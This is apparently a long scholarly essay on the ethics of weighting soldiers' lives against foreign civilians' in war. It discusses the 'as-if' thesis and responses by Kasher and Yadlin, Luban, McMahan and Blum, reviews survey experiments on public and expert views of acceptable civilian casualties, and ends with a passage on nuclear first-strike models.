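*Israel* (Margalit and Walzer, 2009), published in the New York Review of Books, answered the 2005 articles. Avishai Margalit is an Israeli philosopher, and Michael Walzer is an American philosopher whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate about how armies should fight.

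Sloane, in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*, recounts other writers' hypothetical case in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, captures Manara, a kibbutz on Israel's northern border, and the Israeli army decides to retake it. The case has four versions. In the first, the fighters shelter among the Israeli residents. In the second, the people around them are foreign volunteers who support Israel, and in the third they are foreign protesters who oppose its policy towards Lebanon. In the fourth, the residents have already left, and Hezbollah has brought in villagers from southern Lebanon as human shields.

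If Israeli citizens were held hostage, Israeli soldiers would take some risks to avoid killing them. Margalit and Walzer see no reason for soldiers to take fewer risks when the hostages have a different nationality or different opinions. In their view, Israel should therefore accept no more harm to other noncombatants than it would accept to its own captured citizens. This is the *as-if thesis*, that an army should fight among the other side's noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants".

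The thesis requires an army to give foreign civilians the same weight as its own civilians, but leaves open how much either counts relative to a soldier. Suppose the headquarters in the invented case were in one of the army's own towns. An army that would send in the raid there, losing 4 soldiers to spare 50 of its own citizens, must do the same abroad, while an army that would bomb its own town may bomb the foreign one. Counting every life the same is more demanding, since it favours the raid in both places.

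In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin called the Manara cases a strawman. They wrote that Manara is in Israel and therefore under Israel's effective control, and that their principles would protect all four groups. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army that controlled the kibbutz wouldn't have to attack it. In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin replied that a state can have effective control while it is still fighting to impose its will.

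That reply saves the definition but makes the distinction harder to defend. Suppose Hezbollah fighters surround themselves with the same villagers first in Manara and then in a house just across the border. Under it, Israeli soldiers would have to accept danger to protect the villagers in Manara but not in the house. Israel's legal authority over Manara may explain why it must police there, but it seems a poor reason to be more careful about killing the people inside.

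### Objections to the as-if thesis

Sloane, a legal scholar, objects that the standard varies too much between states. North Korea's government would probably expose its own civilians to terrible risks for a military goal. Under the as-if thesis, it could expose its enemies' civilians to the same risks.

This shows that the thesis isn't enough on its own. A government that treats its own people badly doesn't gain a right to treat foreigners badly. In *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011), the legal philosopher Luban offers a version that avoids this problem. He holds that soldiers must take the same minimum care for foreign civilians as they must take for their own. This minimum depends on what soldiers ought to do, not on what a particular government would tolerate. Soldiers may still take heroic risks for their own people that they wouldn't take for strangers.

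The objection Sloane considers most damaging is that no army has ever fought by the as-if thesis. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO bombed Serbian forces but sent in no ground troops. Sloane argues that NATO's generals would almost certainly not have been allowed to run that campaign if the civilians below had been Americans or western Europeans. Yet a committee that reviewed the bombing for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found no clear breach of proportionality. Sloane concludes that the thesis is implausible as law, whatever its merits as an ethical ideal.

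What states do is evidence of what the law is, because practice helps to make customary law, but it is much weaker evidence about ethics. If Sloane is right about what NATO would have done, NATO seems to have given Serbian and Albanian civilians less weight than it would have given its own, which is what Margalit and Walzer object to.

The political scientist Avineri called the thesis preposterous. Avineri wrote that no army can treat an enemy's population as it treats its own, and that no elected leader would promise to put soldiers in as much danger to defend enemy civilians as to defend the country's own. Margalit and Walzer replied that they had never asked for this. They argued that a state must protect its own civilians against attacks from anyone, but must protect foreign civilians only from its own attacks. This answers Avineri but also limits the thesis, because an army that follows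 it need not rescue foreigners from a massacre.

Kasher and Yadlin objected that the thesis would rule out almost any attack. They argued that police officers at home may not kill bystanders to stop a criminal, so an army that treated foreign civilians like its own citizens could never accept civilian deaths, and terrorists would be safe among their neighbours. But in the Manara cases an army retakes a village from a militia, and a state that orders such an attack accepts some danger to the hostages. The worry that terrorists would shelter among civilians is more serious, because fighters gain from doing so whenever an attacker holds back to avoid killing civilians. But that is true of any rule that protects civilians, including the proportionality rule that Kasher and Yadlin accept.

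### The soldier's question

In their 2016 article, Kasher and Yadlin based their case on how a state can justify to its soldiers the risks it exposes them to. They argued that defending the country justifies the risks of the mission itself. They found no good justification for additional risks that soldiers take only to spare a terrorist's neighbours, and called such risks excessive.

They rejected the charge that they wanted "zero risk" for soldiers, since ground combat is always dangerous. They also disputed that soldiers are always safer than the civilians nearby, because the enemy aims at soldiers and lays mines for them, while civilians can often leave or take cover. They thought Walzer's demand that soldiers accept "some risk" was too vague for an army, because each commander would interpret it differently.

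Kasher and Yadlin give examples of how an army can protect civilians without this extra risk. Israel made more than 150,000 warning phone calls during the Gaza war. When a wanted man hides in a building with civilians, the army can bomb it, send in infantry, or use an armoured tractor to start knocking down the walls until everyone comes out. Kasher and Yadlin choose the tractor. Almost anyone would, including someone who weighted every life equally, because it spares both the soldiers and the civilians. The disagreement is about cases where the army has no such option.

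Another of their examples has the same problem. Terrorists in Gaza are about to fire a missile that might kill 20 Israelis. Soldiers would probably arrive too late to stop it, and 10 of them might die fighting to prevent another launch. Bombing the terrorists' building would kill a few neighbours. If these were the expected numbers, equal weighting would also favour bombing, because sending soldiers would lead to about 30 deaths and bombing to a few. The example therefore doesn't support ranking soldiers above foreign civilians.

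Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, argued that Kasher and Yadlin had already accepted "some risk" without admitting it. Proportionality will sometimes rule out the attack that is safest for soldiers, who must then choose a more dangerous one or call off the mission. Kasher and Yadlin also want the army to give warnings even when doing so brings military disadvantages, which usually include danger to soldiers. Walzer agreed that "some risk" gives no precise guidance but thought philosophers in their offices should not offer any. He said a government can answer the soldier's question by explaining that it is trying to avoid killing innocent people.

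Walzer's point about proportionality is strong. His answer to the soldier shows that some extra risk can be justified, but not how much. A soldier could accept that answer and still ask why the risk should be one in ten rather than one in a hundred.

Warning civilians to leave also only partly replaces the need for soldiers to take risks. Margalit and Walzer pointed to Vietnam, where some people always stayed behind after American warnings because they were old or sick, feared looters or had nowhere to go. An army may have to send soldiers to find out who is still there. In the exchange with Avineri, the historian Zeev Sternhell described two Israeli tank shells that hit the home of the Gaza doctor Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish on 16 January 2009, killing three of his daughters and a niece. Israel's defence ministry said soldiers had suspected that people on the third floor were guiding sniper fire,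 and held the doctor responsible for ignoring warnings to leave. Sternhell asked where the family was supposed to go.

### How much danger to accept

Luban comes closest to putting a number on the danger soldiers should accept. He divides the extra risk bombardment creates for civilians by the risk it spares soldiers, and calls the result the *risk transfer ratio*. In the invented case it is 12.5, the same as the break-even exchange rate.

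Luban applies the idea to Frank Richards, a British First World War soldier whom Walzer had discussed. Richards had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. He shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this gave Germans a chance to come out shooting.

Luban uses imaginary odds. If Germans are inside, a warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury. Without a warning he is safe, but any civilians inside are certain to be hurt. If one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans and the rest hold civilians, a warning exposes Richards to a 5 per cent risk. Luban puts the ratio of the civilians' risk without a warning to Richards's risk with one at 20 to 1. This leaves out the chance that no civilians are inside. Including it, with one civilian in each civilian cellar, gives 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18 to 1.

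More generally, if a share *p* of the occupied cellars holds Germans, the ratio is

(1 − *p*) ÷ 0.5*p*,

which equals 1 when *p* is two thirds. Someone who gave Richards and the civilians equal weight would want him to shout unless more than two thirds of the cellars held Germans. With four civilians in each civilian cellar, that threshold rises to nearly nine in ten.

Luban thinks soldiers must not choose tactics with a ratio above 1, because doing so treats their own lives as more valuable than other people's. He thinks they should go further and accept ratios below 1, which amounts to giving a civilian a weight above 1. His reasons are that soldiers, like firefighters, have an honourable job that involves accepting danger, and that they are responsible for controlling the violence they create, much as a company that ships dangerous chemicals is responsible for a spill. But an army can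 ask only so much of one person. A 50 per cent chance of death or injury may be too much to demand of Richards, however good the ratio. A weight on deaths can't express that limit, because the limit concerns how much risk one person bears rather than how many people die.

Some of Luban's critics answer that soldiers are worth more because they are military assets who may save other lives. Luban calls this double counting, since it credits soldiers for their usefulness and civilians only for being alive, even though a civilian might also have saved lives, for example as a surgeon. He would leave out all such guesses, which goes too far when losing a few pilots would clearly leave a city undefended. A planner can count that danger to the city separately from the pilots' lives, as with the cost of training replacements. But McMahan notes that this reason for protecting soldiers has nothing to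 do with nationality. If keeping soldiers alive is essential to a just cause, it can justify exposing the army's own civilians to more danger as well.

Governments may also want to keep casualties among their soldiers low so that voters keep supporting the war. Luban rejects this as a reason to kill more civilians, because an army would then be free to kill more foreigners the less its public was willing to sacrifice.

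### Who benefits and whose cause is just

McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer that soldiers should accept extra danger, but disagrees that all noncombatants should get the same degree of protection. In one of his examples, a government facing a humanitarian intervention imprisons 100 innocent civilians and plans to kill 50 of them at random. The intervening troops can prevent this, but only by a method that kills five of the prisoners or one that kills five neutral civilians. An analyst who counted only deaths and weighted them equally would be indifferent. McMahan would risk the prisoners, because the rescue raises each one's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, while the neutral civilians gain nothing from it.

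Suppose the alternative to killing five prisoners is losing five soldiers. Since the prisoners stand to gain, it isn't unfair for them to bear some of the danger. But soldiers have a professional duty to take risks, and it is generally worse to kill someone than to let someone die. McMahan therefore thinks NATO was entitled to shift some, but not all, of the danger in Kosovo onto the Albanians it was defending. NATO's pilots bombed from high altitude, and none died in combat. The civilians in Gaza were bystanders to Israel's defence of its citizens, so McMahan thinks Israel had less reason to make them share the danger.

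The professional duty is less clear for conscripts. A letter in The New York Review of Books objected that the Israeli army consists mostly of conscripts and reservists, for whom death is not an occupational risk, unlike for professionals. McMahan replies that if a war is just and conscription is fair, conscripts have a duty to accept the job and its dangers. People whom a state unjustly forces to fight may lack that duty, but they still have a reason not to kill innocent people to save themselves.

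McMahan also gives weight to whose cause is just. Soldiers defending people from aggression may sometimes cause civilian deaths as a side effect, because the good they achieve can outweigh the harm. The aggressor's soldiers achieve no good that could outweigh the harm, so their strike would be unjustified however many soldiers it saved. If they attack anyway, a raid will still kill fewer innocent people than a strike.

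| Position | Strike or raid in the invented case? |
|---|---|
| Kasher and Yadlin | Strike, if it is proportionate |
| Margalit and Walzer | Whichever the army would choose in one of its own towns |
| Luban | Raid, unless it asks too much of each soldier |
| McMahan | Raid if the war is just, neither if it is unjust |

More troublingly, McMahan also thinks that civilians who bear responsibility for contributing to an unjust war may lose some of their protection against unintended harm. Kasher and Yadlin similarly mention neighbours who host a terrorist or refuse to leave. But planners rarely know who did what, and many of the people in a building may be children. Almost every army also believes its own cause is just, so McMahan wants the law to protect all civilians equally, even though he thinks morality doesn't.

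### Saving more and killing more

People who defend giving less weight to foreign civilians' lives may be making any of three claims: that foreign lives are worth less, that a state may do more to save its own people, or that it may kill more foreigners to save its own people. Evidence for one claim is often presented as if it supported the others.

Being foreign is a relation between a person and a country, so it can't make a life worth less in itself. For example, a Norwegian doctor might find an Israeli and a Lebanese after an explosion and be able to treat only one. Both would be foreign to the doctor, and each would be foreign to the other. Kasher and Yadlin don't claim that foreign lives are worth less, since they recognise a duty to respect the dignity of every human being.

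The claim that a state may do more to save its own people is much stronger. In 1976 Israel sent soldiers to Entebbe, in Uganda, to free hostages from hijackers. Margalit and Walzer accept that Israel could do this without owing the same to other countries' citizens. Suppose a state can free either 50 of its own citizens or 100 foreigners, at the same risk to its soldiers. Equal weighting favours the foreigners. Yet many people would let the state rescue its citizens, who have paid for its protection and may have nobody else to turn to. Letting it do so implies a weight of at most 0.5 on a foreigner in a rescue, which is a serious objection to using equal weights for every decision.

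Bohrer and Osiel describe a case that tests the claim about killing. An enemy has captured a soldier and is holding her in a house with an elderly couple who can't flee. Her company can rescue her by storming the house. Her state may pay a larger ransom and risk more soldiers for her than it would for a foreigner, since doing so takes nothing from the couple. But storming the house would probably kill them in the crossfire.

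This is why a right to do more for one's own people doesn't include a right to kill more foreigners. The soldier's citizenship gives her a claim to her state's help, but it doesn't cancel the couple's claim not to be killed. Similarly, a parent may spend everything on a sick daughter and nothing on a stranger's child, but may not take that child's medicine. Luban makes the same distinction between two duties to protect. Soldiers have a special duty to protect their compatriots from the enemy, but each of us has a duty to protect other people from our own violence. That duty covers foreigners too, just as drivers must be as careful around pedestrians abroad as they are at home.

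The philosopher Thomas Hurka, whom Sloane cites, thinks the distinction reduces partiality without removing it. Some unintended killing is already permissible in war when the good it achieves is large enough, so a state might give that good more weight when its own citizens benefit. Seth Lazar adds that if the duty not to harm innocent people always took priority, no state could defend itself. Luban replies that soldiers can usually fight at close range instead of giving up. His reply works for the strike and the raid, but not where bombardment is the only way to save people.

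The hardest case for McMahan is one in which an army can save ten of its own civilians from an attack only by killing ten enemy civilians as a side effect. He thinks the army must let its own people die, and admits that most people would find this deeply counterintuitive. He is inclined to make an exception for a parent whose child is in danger, but thinks the ties between fellow citizens are much weaker.

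Partiality also looks less attractive when both sides practise it. Suppose two armies each have ten chances to save one of their soldiers by killing five of the other side's civilians. If both take every chance, each country saves ten soldiers and loses 50 civilians. Even a government that cared only about its own people would prefer a rule that stopped both armies from doing this. This argument depends on the other side following the rule, so it has little force against an enemy that already targets civilians. Even then, the couple still have a claim not to be killed, whatever their government or its fighters do.

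### Enemy soldiers

Almost everyone in this debate wants soldiers to bear more risk to protect civilians, but hardly anyone asks about enemy soldiers. The law of war lets an army kill enemy soldiers while they are asleep, bathing or retreating, without first warning them or trying to capture them. The main exception is for soldiers who have surrendered, have been captured or are too badly injured to fight.

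Blum (2010), in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers*, thinks the law gives soldiers' lives too little value. In one respect, it protects objects more carefully than soldiers. An army may destroy an object only if the object contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage. An army therefore may not bomb an old tank in a museum, but it may kill a soldier who works there as a guide.

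Blum proposes two changes to the law. It would still presume that enemy soldiers are dangerous, but attackers would have to spare those who clearly pose little or no threat, such as cooks, musicians or finance clerks. Attackers would also have to capture or disable enemy soldiers instead of killing them where they could. Kasher, who wants an army to put its own soldiers before foreign civilians, also thinks it should spare enemy soldiers who pose no threat.

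Even a very small weight on enemy soldiers can change a decision. Suppose an army can either bomb a barracks, killing 20 sleeping soldiers, or raid it, killing 2 and capturing 18 but with an even chance of losing one of its own. An army that gives enemy soldiers no weight would bomb the barracks. But if it gives each of them a weight of *v* relative to one of its own soldiers, the raid is better when 18*v* > 0.5, so when *v* is more than about 0.028.

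Equal weighting can even favour not attacking at all. If the army left the barracks alone and the 20 soldiers went on to kill six people, fewer people would die than if it bombed them. Most people would reject this reasoning in ordinary self-defence, where a victim may kill several attackers if there is no other way to survive. McMahan's explanation is that people who take part in an unjust attack can lose their right not to be killed, although their lives are worth as much as anyone's. This explanation fits a willing aggressor better than a frightened conscript, and it doesn't apply to soldiers who are resisting aggression.

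Blum's proposals are more modest than equal weighting, but they still conflict with the usual understanding of military necessity, which allows armies to use the lawful force they need to make the enemy submit as soon as possible, with the least loss of life and resources. That can justify attacking a retreating soldier, who can fight again, or a cook, who can pick up a rifle. Blum answers that killing ordinary soldiers does less to win modern wars than it once did. This is more persuasive for a clerk far from the fighting than for an armoured column retreating to regroup. Blum also sets aside whether killing more soldiers now would save lives by shortening the war, which someone who counted every death would need to know.

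The rule would also be hard to apply. Soldiers can recognise a uniform quickly, but they can't easily tell from a distance whether the person wearing it is a cook. They would need better intelligence and more time, and their enemies could disguise fighters as clerks. Armies with advanced sensors would face stricter demands than armies without them, which might give armies a reason not to buy the technology.

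Blum replies that soldiers already must make harder judgments about fighters who wear no uniform, and that enemies can already disguise themselves as civilians. Blum would drop or change the new rules where they would seriously increase an army's danger or its chance of losing. Strong armies could adopt them first, as policy. That leaves a narrow but workable duty to spare enemy soldiers when an attacker can see that they pose little threat, or can capture them at little extra risk.

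## What weights people give in experiments

Philosophers who argue about soldiers and foreign civilians often appeal to what most people would accept. Survey researchers test this by describing an invented military decision, randomly varying one detail between respondents and comparing the answers. Inferring weights from these answers requires the same caution as inferring them from a commander's decisions, because respondents may care about more than the deaths.

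### Twenty thousand soldiers or an Iranian city

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino, 2017), the best-known of these experiments, gave Americans a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. According to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017), a representative sample in July 2015 read a made-up news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship in response to sanctions, and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops on to Tehran, losing 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war.

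One figure in the table comes from a talk by Sagan that The Harvard Crimson covered (2017). Sagan and Valentino give the others in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power*, a later exchange about the study.

| Air strike | Iranian civilians killed | Break-even weight | Support for the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 0.2 | 56% preferred it |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 0.2 | 67% preferred it |
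| Nuclear | 2 million | 0.01 | Almost 60% approved |

If only the listed deaths matter, a respondent who prefers the option that kills 100,000 civilians gives each civilian at most 0.2 times the weight of an American soldier. The third row is harder to interpret, because people can approve of a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. Someone who approves of a decision that kills 2 million civilians may therefore still give each civilian a weight above 0.01.

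The strikes in the first two rows kill the same number of people, but support differs by 11 percentage points depending on the weapon, so respondents weighed more than deaths. Blame mattered too, since a large majority of those who favoured the nuclear strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. Respondents may also have assumed facts that the story left out. Someone who assumed that the ground war would kill 80,000 Iranian civilians could weight every life equally and still prefer the strike that killed 100,000, because it would kill 20,000 more civilians but save 20,000 soldiers. The same reasoning cannot plausibly explain support for the strike that killed 2 million, because it would require assuming that the ground war would kill nearly as many.

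In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) repeated a key question from the study with some variations and reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to UMass Amherst, over 80 per cent of their respondents agreed strongly or somewhat that civilians should never be the object of attack. Respondents who first answered questions about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of striking the city, regardless of their knowledge of the law or their view of the principle.

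Carpenter and Montgomery think a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. Sagan and Valentino think a survey understates support, because it can't recreate the urgency and anger of a war. Both could be right about what influences people, since in a real crisis lawyers and clergy would raise the moral question and television would show the sinking ship. Neither survey shows which would matter more.

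### Compatriots, soldiers and strangers

The Iran story compares soldiers with civilians and Americans with foreigners at the same time. In *Weighing Lives in War* (2020), Sagan and Valentino separated these comparisons by asking Americans about a fictional US operation in Afghanistan. Respondents accepted more unintended deaths among foreign civilians than among American ones to destroy an important target. They were also less willing to risk American soldiers to protect foreign civilians than to protect American civilians. Both results conflict with the as-if thesis, under which an army owes the two groups of civilians the same care.

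Respondents also distinguished among foreigners, accepting more deaths among Afghans than among citizens of a neutral state such as India. They may have thought that Afghans stood to gain from the operation, held them partly responsible for the war, or simply associated them with the enemy. McMahan would accept the potential gain as a reason, but would accept responsibility as a reason only for people who really were responsible.

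Many respondents valued compatriots' lives much more highly even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. Their choices are therefore poor evidence of what they believe is right.

Few respondents seem to follow a strict order of priority, though. *Not Just a War Theory*, another study of American opinion, found that most people would risk some soldiers' lives to prevent a larger number of foreign civilian deaths. They also accepted fewer civilian deaths when the target mattered less. Both results imply that respondents gave some weight to foreign civilians' lives, but the study also found a heavy bias towards protecting American soldiers.

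The size of that bias varies by country. In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) ran survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel on whether an army should protect its own soldiers or foreign civilians. They tested whether the answers depended on self-interest, nationalism, or whether respondents thought soldiers had consented to risk their lives. Nationalism and perceived consent helped explain why individuals differed. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put soldiers first, and were also more nationalistic and less likely to think soldiers had consented.

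The finding on consent matches the philosophers' dispute about conscripts, since Israel drafts most of its soldiers and the other two countries rely on volunteers. But it doesn't prove that conscription causes the difference, because Israelis also live much closer to the people their army fights, and three countries are too few to separate such explanations.

People's responses to foreign deaths also depend on who the victims are and how they die. Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) used a long-running survey and four experiments to study how news of civilian casualties affects support for American involvement in other countries' wars. The news raised support by evoking empathy, but only when the victims came from allied countries, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement*. Hua and Jamieson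 (2022), in *Whose lives matter*, found that people oppose a conflict more when they see its casualties as members of their own racial group.

*What I don't know can hurt you* (2024) reports five experiments, with 2,204 participants, about a pilot who can bomb a dangerous target only by also killing a bystander. Few people endorsed the bombing when the bystander was an innocent civilian, but more than twice as many did when nobody knew who the bystander was. Some of that increase is reasonable, because an unknown person might be a fighter. If the chance of that is even, and a fighter's death has a weight of zero, the bystander's expected weight is half a civilian's. But a planner who gives every unidentified person a low weight has a reason not to find out who they are.

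Intention also matters. Inkstick's *Deep Dive* reports on a Cornell dissertation by Stephen Roblin, who ran six survey experiments, two of them with nationally representative samples. Support for using force fell when civilian deaths were described as foreseeable rather than accidental, and fell further when they were described as intentional. A single weight on each death can't reproduce that pattern, because it counts a death the same in all three cases.

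### What the experts say

Officers and lawyers have to judge whether an attack is proportionate, which members of the public rarely have to do. In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) put the question to 289 academics from 11 countries who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 ordinary Americans.

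Participants read that country B had unjustly invaded country A two weeks earlier. Country A could bomb the enemy's general headquarters, which had considerable strategic value, or a fairly small air base, one of the enemy's three. Both were near crowded neighbourhoods, and country A could not gain the same advantage with less harm. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could answer that no civilian deaths were permissible, that almost any number was permissible, or that there was a limit, which they then had to name. They could also decline to answer.

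Ordinary Americans split about evenly among the three substantive answers. The academics and officers mostly avoided both extremes, which suggests that they understood the principle of proportionality. But those who named a limit disagreed widely about what it was.

| Group | Headquarters: median limit | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median limit | Air base: middle half of answers |
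|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Ordinary Americans | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Within the middle half of the academics' answers, the highest limit on deaths at the headquarters was ten times the lowest. A few participants named enormous numbers, so the officers' average limit for the headquarters was 11,448, more than 200 times their median. These figures cover only the people willing to name a limit, which for the headquarters meant 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 ordinary Americans.

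Answers varied with nationality, but little with field of study or combat experience. American academics and officers tended to name higher limits than their non-American counterparts and to disagree more among themselves. Statman and colleagues measured disagreement by dividing the spread of the middle half of the answers by the median, and treated a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. American officers scored 5.43 on the headquarters. The lowest score, 1.15, came from the non-American academics.

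Israeli officers named lower limits than American officers, but the Israeli public was the most protective of soldiers in the survey by Dill and colleagues. These results are compatible because the first compares civilians with a military target and the second compares them with soldiers, and because officers may differ from the public. The officers answered several years before the war in Gaza that began in 2023, so their answers are weak evidence of the limits Israel used there.

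Before giving a limit, some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. The researchers also varied the order of the two targets. They report that these details influenced the academics and the ordinary Americans but not the officers. The evidence for this is weak, since none of the effects is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The evidence that experts disagree is much stronger.

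People may disagree even if they value a civilian's life equally, because the story doesn't specify how many lives destroying the headquarters would save. Suppose two officers both give a civilian a weight of 0.4, but one expects the attack to save 50 soldiers and the other expects 20. Their limits will be 125 and 50 civilian deaths. In a response published with the study, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes the spread partly to different estimates of the military advantage, and also to different moral intuitions and the vagueness of the rule. Kremnitzer recommends expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible. An experiment that stated this number could separate disagreement about weights from disagreement about how many lives the attack would save.

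Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient that converts military value into permissible deaths, "but they couldn't". A programmer who wanted to take a weight from the experts would have to choose which expert to follow. The journal version, *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), concludes that proportionality may not reliably protect civilians even when both sides try to obey it.

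*Left-Right Ideological Differences in Moral Judgments* (Elad-Strenger, Statman and Kessler, 2025) reports six studies in Israel and the United States that used a similar attack on a headquarters to examine political differences. Every story involved a war of self-defence, so that participants judged the attack and not the decision to fight (Petrova, 2026, *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war*). Right-leaning participants consistently accepted more civilian deaths than left-leaning ones. The gap appeared whether the enemy was real or fictional, and whether participants imagined themselves as citizens of the attacking country or as neutral observers. It also appeared in a study conducted as the war between Israel and Hamas broke out in 2023.

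Concern about harm and fairness to individuals explained the gap better than group loyalty did. In the last study, participants saw data suggesting that their political allies accepted, or opposed, civilian casualties. This changed what they believed about their allies but not the number of deaths they themselves accepted. Each participant's number therefore seems to reflect a fairly stable value, but that value differs between voters, so a "public weight" could change with each election.

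### Numbing and crowding out

The psychologist Paul Slovic has described two ways people's decisions can depart from their values. One is *psychic numbing*, in which concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of deaths. Statman and colleagues relate it to a general rule of perception, that people notice a given difference less as the quantities get larger. Ten deaths feel much worse than one, but 1,010 hardly feel worse than 1,001.

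Suppose that concern grows with the square root of the number killed. Then 2 million deaths cause only about 4.5 times as much concern as 100,000 deaths, although 20 times as many people die. The implied weight on each person falls by nearly four fifths solely because more people die.

Such a rule also makes a ranking depend on how a planner groups the deaths. Four strikes that kill 25 people each would score 5 apiece, or 20 in total, while one strike that kills 300 would score about 17. The rule would therefore rank the single strike as less harmful, although it kills 200 more people. This is a good reason not to copy psychic numbing into software, even for someone who thinks foreign lives should count for less.

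Sagan's finding that support hardly changed between 100,000 and 2 million deaths looks like extreme numbing, but large differences in the weights respondents gave Iranian civilians could also explain it. If about 60 per cent used a weight below 0.01 and the rest used one above 0.2, each group would give the same answer at both death tolls, even if everyone took the numbers into account. Testing death tolls of 20,000 and 20 million would help distinguish the two explanations.

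Slovic's other effect is the *prominence effect*, in which the consideration that seems most important crowds out the rest when people choose. *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides & Mass Atrocities* (Wexler, 2015) discusses how it might explain why the United States so rarely intervenes to stop mass killing. Officials say, and may sincerely believe, that foreign lives matter a great deal. But when they decide whether to intervene, national security dominates, and they never fully weigh those lives against it.

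The rarity of interventions is weak evidence for this on its own. Wexler points out that the UN Charter restricts the use of force, that permanent members of the Security Council can veto an authorisation, and that acting without one is politically damaging. Officials might also have weighed everything properly and concluded that a rescue would fail.

If the effect is real, though, the weight implied by a person's decision can be much lower than the weight that person would give if asked directly. This may help explain why Americans in Dana's climate surveys valued foreign lives almost equally while respondents to the Iran story did not, though the scenarios also differ in who does the killing.

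Wexler suggests that the Atrocities Prevention Board, which President Obama set up, could estimate how many lives each option puts at risk, and perhaps put a monetary value on those lives to compare them with security costs. The board could also open meetings with a short account of people in danger. Including deaths in a calculation makes them harder to forget, but an official who has already decided can still choose a weight that supports the decision.

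### From public opinion to a rule

Even if the surveys had produced a single stable weight of 0.2 on foreign civilians, we would still have to assume that the public has the authority to set the weight before concluding that an army, or software that ranks the army's options, should use it.

There is a serious democratic case for this premise. Somebody has to choose the weights, and officers and officials now do so through mostly secret rules. Citizens pay for the army, supply its soldiers and live with its wars. The experts can't claim to know the right number, since they disagree by a factor of ten. Dill and colleagues note that public opinion strongly affects how democracies wage war, so a government that adopted weights its voters rejected might be unable to keep them.

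Bazargan-Forward (2018), in a philosophical article also called *Weighing Lives in War*, argues that when a country fights a just war, its civilians entrust their right of self-defence to the military. This permits the military to give their lives more weight than those of enemy civilians. The argument could strengthen the case, because if the permission comes from citizens, perhaps they should decide how far to use it. But it applies only to just wars and supports only a partial discount on enemy civilians' lives. People also can't choose to remove the limits on their right of self-defence, so they can't remove them by entrusting the right to an army.

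Citizens have the clearest authority over what belongs to them, so they can decide how much money to spend on rescuing foreigners. They also have a strong claim to decide how much danger their soldiers should face. But foreigners have a claim not to be killed, however the attacking country's citizens vote.

Sagan and Valentino don't treat their results as guidance either. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power* they call the support they found "deeply troubling" and propose research on how to reduce it. Public views also change over time. In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the atomic bombings of Japan, but only 46 per cent thought them right in a 2015 poll that Sagan commissioned. A system that took its weights from the 1945 poll would have needed new ones by 2015.

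Another problem is that the public's weight can depend on how the analyst asks for it. Support for bombing the Iranian city varied with the weapon named and with whether questions about ethics came first. A defender of public weights could reasonably reply that people give better answers when they know who the victims are and have thought about the law, but the analyst would then be relying on a standard of good judgment that didn't come from the poll.

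*Paying Not to Know* (Levy, Shayo and Yanay, 2025) reports a survey experiment in Israel and Jordan about news of civilian victims in the Gaza war. Both Israeli Jews and Jordanian Arabs were substantially less willing to read about the other side's victims than about their own, mostly because of social identity and group norms. Voters who avoid such news can't easily give an informed view of how much those victims should count.

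None of the American surveys questioned the people who would be bombed. Suppose that everyone who would die under either option in the Iran story voted for the option they would survive. The 20,000 soldiers would choose the strike and the 100,000 civilians would choose the invasion, so support for the strike would be 17 per cent instead of 56. If the strike killed 2 million civilians, support would be 1 per cent. Researchers can ask people in war zones what they think, as Dill did in *Distinction, Necessity, and Proportionality*, a study of Afghan civilians' attitudes to the harm that war does.

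A vote among the potential victims mostly measures which group is larger. A fairer question would ask people to choose without knowing whether they would be a soldier or a civilian. With an equal chance of being any of the 120,000, each would face an 83 per cent risk of death under the strike and 17 per cent under the invasion, and would presumably choose the invasion. But this question produces equal weights by design, because people know only their chance of dying when they choose. Someone who thinks it matters that Iran fired first, or that the soldiers volunteered, would object that the question leaves this out.

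## Nuclear models that count enemy losses as a gain

Some models of nuclear war put a negative weight on the other country's losses. If two wars would do the same damage at home, the one that does more damage to the other country scores better.

Analysts built these models to answer the narrow question of whether either side in a crisis between two nuclear powers has a reason to strike first. In 1960, Thomas Schelling wrote that one incentive to start a total war is "the fear of being a poor second for not going first". Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general, quotes the line in *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir that RAND published in 2008. Kent worried that leaders who wanted peace might still strike first if their country would suffer much less that way than by waiting. Leaders on the other side would know this and have the same reason to hurry.

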